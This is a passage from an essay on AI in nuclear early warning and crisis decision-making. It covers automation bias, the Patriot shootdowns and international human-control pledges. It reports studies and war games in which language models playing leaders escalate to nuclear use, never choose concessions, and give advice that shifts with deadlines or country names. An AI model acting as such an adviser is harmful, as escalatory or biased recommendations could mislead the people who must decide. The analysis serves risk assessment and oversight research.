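Because attacks are so rare, even a nearly perfect warning system raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks for an attack once an hour, and the chance that one is under way at any given check is 1 in 10 million. The system detects an attack 99.9% of the time and raises a false alarm once in a million checks when there is none, or about once in 114 years, which is a far lower rate than any real warning system has achieved.

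Over 10 billion checks, the system will detect 999 of about 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 9% of its roughly 11,000 alarms will therefore be real.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and fails independently of the first, both will detect an attack in about 998 of 1,000 cases, but they will raise a false alarm together only once in a trillion checks. An alarm from both is therefore almost certainly real.

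That near-certainty depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that whenever the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second has a 10% chance of giving one too. Joint false alarms then number about 1,000 in 10 billion checks, as many as the real attacks, and the chance that a joint alarm is real drops to about 50%.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
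|---|---|
| 1 in a million (independent) | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| Certain | 9% |

Engineers have to judge this dependence between the sensors' errors from the design, because false alarms are too rare for them to measure it by waiting for errors. At one false alarm in 114 years from the first sensor, it would take more than a thousand years to see whether the second repeated one in ten of them.

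Machine learning can undo the independence of satellites and radars. If the same team trains the classifiers for satellite and radar data on the same simulated attacks, both may learn the same wrong pattern for an attack. A faulty update could damage both at once. If a single model combines all the data into a single score, operators may not see that the radar and satellite data conflicted.

Lin argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 exercise for a real attack, since a realistic exercise reproduces what the sensors would show. This depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI that received only NORAD's processed data would probably have been fooled, but one that also received the direct feeds from satellites and radars would have had the same evidence as the officers who recognised the mistake. Designers should therefore not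 make AI the only route by which sensor data reach people.

The example also shows why alarms are hard to interpret in a crisis. Suppose tension makes an attack 100 times more likely, raising the chance per check to 1 in 100,000. A single alarm is then real about 91% of the time, even though the sensor is no better. But if exercises, jamming and unfamiliar launches also make false alarms 100 times more common, the figure falls back to 9%. Officers are likely to notice the increased danger but may find it much harder to tell how much less reliable their sensor has become.

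### Better discrimination and more time

Optimists start from past false alarms, many of which had causes that software could learn to recognise. Hays suggests that AI might help distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, among other things. Debris caused the October 1979 alarm, and sunlight probably caused Petrov's. Agahi adds that AI could look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor. In June 1980 the reported number of missiles fluctuated in ways that no attack would produce, which even a simple check on outgoing messages might have caught.

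This argument is strong for errors that resemble earlier ones but weaker for new kinds of error, and most of the famous false alarms were new when they happened. A classifier developed before September 1983 might have had no training examples of high clouds reflecting sunlight at the equinox. Still, removing familiar false alarms would let operators give more attention to unfamiliar ones, if they stay in practice at investigating them.

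Optimists also hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to decide. AI could shorten steps such as comparing readings and briefing the president, but the gain is limited because no software can make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. If AI saved two minutes, a president who would have had ten minutes to decide would have twelve.

Acting on the satellites alone would save much more time, but it would remove the independent check that raised the probability that an alarm was real from 9% to near certainty. Hays warns that automation may tempt people to bypass the sensors they need for corroboration, and recommends putting resilience ahead of speed. The workshop participants worried that leaders who receive an analysis sooner may feel they have to decide sooner, and so may gain no extra time to decide.

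The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time before adopting AI. A state could drop plans to launch on warning from its doctrine. Lin observes that scrapping silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, because a state would no longer need to fire them before an attack destroyed them. Scrapping these missiles would protect against a mistaken launch more than any improvement in classifiers, but it would also remove weapons that an enemy now has to plan to destroy.

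Lin argues more broadly that the risk of an AI application depends on the nuclear forces it supports. A classifier with a given error rate could start a war in a state that launches on warning but cause only a brief alarm in a state that waits.

### Where the pessimists are strongest

Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but expects the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the benefits. Shanahan worries most about AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed or could feed into them. An error in a program that nobody regards as nuclear could pass from one system to the next and reach the president as an established fact.

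Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are one possible route. In 2025 Shanahan considered them too brittle and opaque for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions, and called for analysts to disclose any use of them. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaint about brittleness is weaker, but the case for disclosure is still as strong. If three intelligence agencies each draft an assessment with the help of the same model, a leader may count three confirmations where there is only one. This is the same problem as with the dependent sensors, and a better model does not remove it unless it never makes mistakes.

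AI could also make false alarms more dangerous even if it is not used in warning systems. Lin and Shanahan both describe a state that uses AI and better sensors to find an opponent's submarines, and Shanahan also includes mobile missile launchers. An opponent that lost confidence that these weapons would survive an attack could no longer safely wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real, however good its classifiers were.

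Decision support raises harder problems than detection. Hays imagines tools that simulate how an adversary might react and point out options that nobody in the room has considered. These could help a president who has only seen a short list of strikes, especially if one of the overlooked options is to wait. But there is no large set of past cases for checking forecasts of how a particular leader will react to a nuclear threat, and the KGB's VRYAN model had the same problem.

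A program can influence a decision without recommending anything. Hays classes the automatic sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it changes which facts leaders see. Hays gives the same rating to software that reroutes communications and accidentally leaves out someone who should be part of the decision.

American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Whatever part AI played in it, people judging a nuclear warning would have far less time to check than people planning an air campaign.

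Optimists and pessimists disagree less about individual uses of AI than about AI in general. Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky. Lin's example of a safe use is predicting when parts will fail, and the example of a dangerous one is recommending what to do in a crisis. Judged by the six conditions, a filter for false missile tracks falls between the two.

| Condition for lower risk | Predicting worn parts | Filtering false missile tracks | Recommending action in a crisis |
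|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | Not if it hides a real launch | No |
| Civilian industry does something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| There is a clear ground truth | Yes | For launches, but not for attacks | No |
| The rest of the system can work without it | Yes | If operators can still see every track | If staff keep their skills |
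| Something else can limit the worst failure | Inspections | Other sensors | The leader's own judgement |

The filter is worth using if it only sorts the tracks, with the most likely missiles first. Deleting the less likely tracks would be much riskier. Ranking saves nearly as much attention as deleting them and still lets a person find a launch that the classifier misclassified.

### Hackers and the war games

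NC3 used to run largely on analogue equipment, which gave hackers little to attack. Hays describes how moving to digital systems brings speed and resilience but also new weaknesses. AI adds software and data that an intruder could corrupt, but it can also help defenders by detecting intrusions and rerouting messages faster than people could. Because an intruder might block a lawful order or forge a warning, the work on NC3 cybersecurity that Scharre and Depp mention may serve both the "always" and the "never" demands.

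In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used war games to study what leaders might do if they knew about such weaknesses. The 580 players worked in teams, each acting as the government of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command was vulnerable to one.

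In the games, teams that knew their own command was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. This gives little support to the common fear that a government in this position would fire early, before it lost the ability to. The more serious danger came from teams that had a cyber weapon of their own. They trusted it too much, and having it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

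Some vulnerable teams also became more willing to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate the response, so that a cut link could not prevent retaliation. They protected the always requirement at the expense of the never requirement, as the designers of Perimeter and of American predelegation had done.

Players in a game do not bear the consequences of a nuclear war, and real leaders might be more cautious or more frightened. But the result agrees with the Soviet evidence that doubts about the chain of command, more than doubts about the weapons, make automation attractive. It also suggests a risk in adding AI to the command system. If leaders suspect that an enemy has corrupted the software, they may hand over more of the launch decision in advance, either to officers or to simpler machines they believe cannot be hacked.

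## Human judgement beside machine advice

Officials usually answer doubts about automation in nuclear command by promising to keep a human in the loop. This protects the never requirement only if the person notices when the machine is wrong and acts on it. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 did so, as did Petrov in 1983, but the US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq in 2003 did not.

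### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot combines a radar, a control station and launchers that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the most useful public account of what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades.

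Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated very high risks. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. Crews therefore used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

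According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, which meant giving the system a good deal of autonomy. On 23 March, Patriot classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, says the British eventually blamed a fault in the radio signal that identified the Tornado as friendly. If the British were right, the crew had a wrong classification on the screen and no friendly signal to contradict it.

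Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher back to ready.

In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was the third airman to die in the two shootdowns, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported.

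A person took the deciding step before the F-18 was hit, but he either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped it. Hawley thought this was unfair and blamed hindsight. General Michael Vane, then head of Army air defence, asked how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

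A second operator was not much of a safeguard either, because a faulty display was likely to mislead both operators. Tim Carey, who ran the Patriot product line at its manufacturer, Raytheon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that during a battle "both soldiers have exactly the same display up" and confirm targets together.

### What the Army's researchers concluded

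In early 2004, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was worried about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley's team largely agreed with him but put most of the blame on the Army, which had taught crews to trust the system without question, trained them in rote drills, and cut both training and the experience level of crews after 1991. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the simulators also did not train operators to deal with false targets.

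Pentagon rules already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley found that officials often thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley has a stake in this account, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But one of the lead technical specialists on the Army's own investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The laboratory later published a report under the same title, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

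The Army now tells trainees that the system can be wrong and teaches them to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that operational tests still produced the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events did not go as planned.

One confused officer is less likely to cause a disaster in nuclear warning than in air defence, because more people examine a nuclear warning and a launch requires an order from the top. But no warning officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack, while Patriot crews can practise against real aircraft.

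### Missing what the machine misses

Psychologists had produced both kinds of automation error in the laboratory before the war. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight-simulation study in 1999 in which volunteers had to monitor a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The researchers distinguished two errors:

- **Omission:** the person misses a problem because the aid does not point it out.
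- **Commission:** the person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid, even though the gauges contradict it.

Volunteers with the aid made both errors, and volunteers with only the gauges did better at the monitoring task. Everyone could see the gauges, which were always right, so the volunteers with the aid had all the information they needed. In later experiments, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were about as prone to these errors as individuals.

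Automation bias can undermine both the "always" and the "never" requirements in early warning. Operators could accept a false alarm, a commission error that threatens "never", or overlook a launch that the software had filtered out, an omission error that threatens "always".

Knowing something about AI does not necessarily keep people from relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. They registered their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

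That result is worrying for nuclear command, because many senior officers and political leaders probably know a little about AI and few know a lot. The participants, though, were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes. Trust also varied with the task's difficulty and the adviser's stated competence, so a government could increase over-reliance just by describing a warning system as excellent.

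### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also trust a good machine too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

The Army's experience after the F-18 shootdown shows how distrust of a machine can weaken a defence. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Hawley wrote that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Hawley also warned that in a mass attack,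 operators who supervise the machine too closely could be overwhelmed.

What matters is whether a reviewer can tell good warnings from bad ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system raises 1,000 false warnings and 100 real ones over a very long period:

| Reviewer | False warnings accepted | Real warnings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rejects half, at random | 500 | 50 |
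| Rejects 95% of false warnings and 5% of real ones | 50 | 5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 |

Greater scepticism only moves a reviewer from the first row towards the last, much as raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed launches. Only the reviewer in the third row does well on both, which requires evidence that differs between real and false warnings. A reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict has little to judge it by beyond a general sense of how likely an attack is.

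### Language models as crisis advisers

A large language model can give a leader a recommended course of action and reasons for it, which may be harder to resist than the label a Patriot display gives an operator. Researchers have mostly studied such models by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early set of these games with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the models chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in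 rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Rivera and colleagues also raised a concern that has held up better. They thought a machine that only advised was safer than one with authority to act, but that busy officials might come to carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation". The machine would then be making the decisions, even though a person signed them.

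### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate tournament with newer models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

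On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Sometimes the program simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons for use on or near the battlefield. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The models differed as follows:

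| Model | Games with tactical use | Games with strategic threats | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both through simulated accidents |

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

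GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when a scenario had a deadline, in all of those games compared with 17% of the others. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini, predicted that it would probably keep avoiding nuclear weapons. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war.

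This matters because human reviewers learn how far to trust a machine mostly in calm conditions. An official who had worked with a cautious machine adviser for a year could be as wrong about it as Gemini was. The evidence is suggestive at best, though, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios whose other features may have contributed, and 21 games are too few for precise rates.

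### Asking for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI came closer to testing models as advisers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), they asked eight models what a government should do in 151 situations written by specialists. Half were crises in which the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

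The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on these crises, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. For 95% of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. Game length may therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

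The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

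Adding sentences to the question that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike also raised the rate of nuclear recommendations, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

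Changing the country had a larger effect. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

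An informal test suggests that some newer models are still sensitive to country names. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery when the strike would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. Playing the United States against China, it chose to strike in 10 of 12 runs. When Fitoussi swapped only the countries, it never chose to strike. This is weak evidence about nuclear advice, because the larger Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern and the weapon was not nuclear, but it is still a good reason to swap the names when testing an adviser.

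### What a game can show about a command post

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to reading much into such games. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that war games exist to study human judgement, and that a game without humans provides data only about models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private.

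The rules of a game can also encourage escalation. In Payne's tournament, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Destroying cities carried no separate penalty to reflect what it would mean to a real government, so a model that escalated may have been playing the game well.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory came across this possibility in their own games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times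 and their models wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. A few hundred games with one model, varying the goal and the format of the moves separately, could probably identify the cause.

Payne answers the general objection by arguing that the results matter even if nobody hands over launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but models already advise human strategists. League and Dawson add that if people and machines increasingly make decisions together, researchers need to study both.

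Both sides are right about different claims. The rates of nuclear use in war games are very weak evidence of how often a real AI adviser would recommend it, because the adviser would have different instructions, documents and goals. But if a model's advice changes with a deadline or a country's name, a government has reason to check for the same fault before using a similar model. Matlin (2026) takes roughly this view in *Position*. He would use open-ended war games to expose failures in AI advisers, but would not accept a good performance as proof that an adviser is safe.

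The largest gap in the evidence is how officials would respond to machine advice in a nuclear crisis. Payne's games and the benchmark had no human who could accept or reject a recommendation, while Horowitz and Kahn studied people on a much simpler task. A better experiment would give experienced officials a simulated crisis, limited time, and a model that is sometimes badly wrong, and measure how often they overrule it when they should and when they should not.

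### What makes human review work

Reviewers need enough time to evaluate a machine's advice rather than simply agree with it. Automation can increase the time they need, because an operator who has only been watching must first work out what is happening. Hawley found that such operators notice problems later and take longer to step in. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would face the same difficulty. Faster software does not help if the time it saves is spent reading more material. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

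Reviewers also need information that has not passed through the machine they are checking. The American officers of 1979 could look at direct feeds from satellites and radars, while Patriot's two operators shared one display. Reviewers of a language model's advice likewise need access to the original intelligence reports. Asking the model the same question repeatedly will expose unstable advice but not a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A second company's model may not help much if it was trained on the same books on strategy.

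Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. A serious false warning is so rare that an officer might never see one on duty, but an exercise can present a dozen in a week, mixed with real attacks so that officers do not learn to reject every warning. Exercise data must stay off live screens, where it caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979. Hawley recommends that crews learn through experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. Practice alone will not make up for a bad display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among people as highly trained as pilots.

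Finally, reviewers need the authority to disagree with the machine. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system and then proposed to punish an officer for failing to overrule it. A warning officer who expects to be blamed for missing an attack, but not for passing on a false alarm that the computer rated as reliable, has a reason to pass on such alarms.

In a nuclear force, the authority to refuse can weaken the always requirement if it extends to lawful orders. Commanders can limit this risk by giving warning officers wide freedom to call a warning doubtful and launch crews much less freedom to refuse an authenticated order. If a warning officer then wrongly doubts a real attack, the mistake delays retaliation but does not prevent it, as long as the weapons and someone with authority to order their use survive the delay.

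## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Four nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. France, Britain and the United States made the promise together in 2022, and China agreed to a narrower version with the United States in 2024. The two versions cover different parts of the chain from sensor to launch, and both leave some cases open to dispute.

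### Three texts and their force

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its members meet about every five years to review it. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the August 2022 review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy, so keeping the pledge required no change. They did not mention artificial intelligence, so the pledge applies to rule-based systems as well as systems that use machine learning.

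The promise is political, so no court can enforce it. The governments offered it as one of several measures for the whole conference to endorse. The conference endorsed none of them, because Russia rejected the final document over passages about the war in Ukraine.

The same list contains a less famous promise that is just as relevant to automation. The three governments said they would keep "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options. The United States would find that hard to honour in the most important case, deciding whether to launch under attack, because its president might have less than ten minutes.

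In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. The statement created no legal duty, and Biden left office nine weeks later. It mattered because China agreed to it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, and says Beijing had until then avoided a public declaration on the subject. The United States gave up little, since a Biden administration memorandum from a month earlier had already forbidden the use of AI to get around the existing launch procedures.

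The American promise also has a basis in statute, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. In the U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, lawmakers first wrote that AI could help secure early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of weapons. They then made it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". They named three things to protect: the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

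The FY2025 NDAA section does not ensure that final authorisation stays with people, because Congress wrote "should", defined none of the safeguards, and attached no penalty or duty to report. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, overstates its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by presenting it as a guarantee. Still, only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas a president can revoke a memorandum alone. An official who proposed to automate the launch crews' work would also have to explain why the proposal did not contradict declared national policy.

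### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, whether or not they include AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks those states to tell other governments, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put the policies into practice. The resolution is only a recommendation, despite the word "demands".

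The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's record. A month earlier the First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the text by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States and Russia voted no. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so none of the governments that had already made some version of the promise supported a resolution asking others to make it.

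The American objection that Klare quotes was to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the US delegation said risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The same worry may explain the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but that text also gave nuclear-armed states other reasons to object. It describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it calls for governments to publish doctrine that they usually keep secret.

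France, Britain and the United States probably disliked the resolution's disarmament language, or did not want states without nuclear weapons to write the rules. The demand for human control is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since their own 2022 wording was about as broad. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, also lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on the resolution, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

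### The five states outside the pledge

The resolution's preamble takes note of promises by only China, the United States, France and Britain. It attributes the 2022 wording only to France and Britain, though the United States co-wrote it. The drafters may have thought one mention of the United States was enough, or doubted that the Trump administration still stood by the broader promise.

Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are bound by none of these promises. What they have said or done in public is thin evidence of their plans:

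- **Russia** voted against both resolutions. That does not show that it wants to automate launch, since the United States cast the same votes with Section 1638 on its books.
- **North Korea** voted against the resolution on military AI in general. Its 2022 law on an "automatic" nuclear strike comes closer than any other public text to a promise in the opposite direction.
- **Israel** also voted against the general resolution. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep people in control of them.
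- **India** published a summary of its doctrine in 2003 under which only the civilian political leadership can authorise nuclear retaliation. That implies a human decision, but it predates the debate over AI.
- **Pakistan** has never published a full nuclear doctrine.

The United Nations listed five opponents and five abstainers for the general resolution, and neither India nor Pakistan was among them. Both therefore seem more comfortable with discussing military AI than with a text about their nuclear command.

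The division roughly fits the hypothesis of Horowitz and colleagues that insecure nuclear states accept riskier automation. The three Western powers have submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, so they lose little by renouncing a machine that launches on its own. North Korea would lose more. Russia fits less well because it also has a large and varied force, though it inherited Perimeter and the fear that produced it. A norm that only secure states accept has the least effect on the states most tempted to automate launch.

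### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The next day, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a China–US AI Dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

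Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Those details matter more than the announcement. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines because of a faulty chip, and a quick message to Moscow could have explained the movement. But in 1995 Norway notified Russia of its research rocket in advance, and the notice never reached the radar crews. A channel between two treasuries or foreign ministries could fail in the same way during an alarm that lasts half an hour. If the two sides conclude the military memorandum, it may be more useful for nuclear warning, because the officers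 who handle alarms are more likely to be on the line.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". He also put it more narrowly, saying both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

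China's account was more general, referring to AI as a whole rather than to military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement on military AI would work.

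The Shenzhen agreement is therefore broader than the Lima affirmation, because it covers all major military action and not only nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in several ways. It is known mainly from one official's television interview, and Bessent's two versions differ over which decisions count. Being "involved" is also much less than being in control, since even a junior officer who presses a key at a computer's prompt is involved. Unless the two governments publish something clearer, the Lima sentence remains the better statement of what China has accepted on nuclear weapons.

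### Where the decision begins

People controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so the American and Soviet governments would have complied with the Lima affirmation throughout. Soviet leaders would have complied even if they had believed the satellite warning in 1983 and launched, because a person would have given the order. The affirmation rules out letting a machine start a nuclear war by itself, but it does nothing to prevent a person from starting one because of a machine's false warning.

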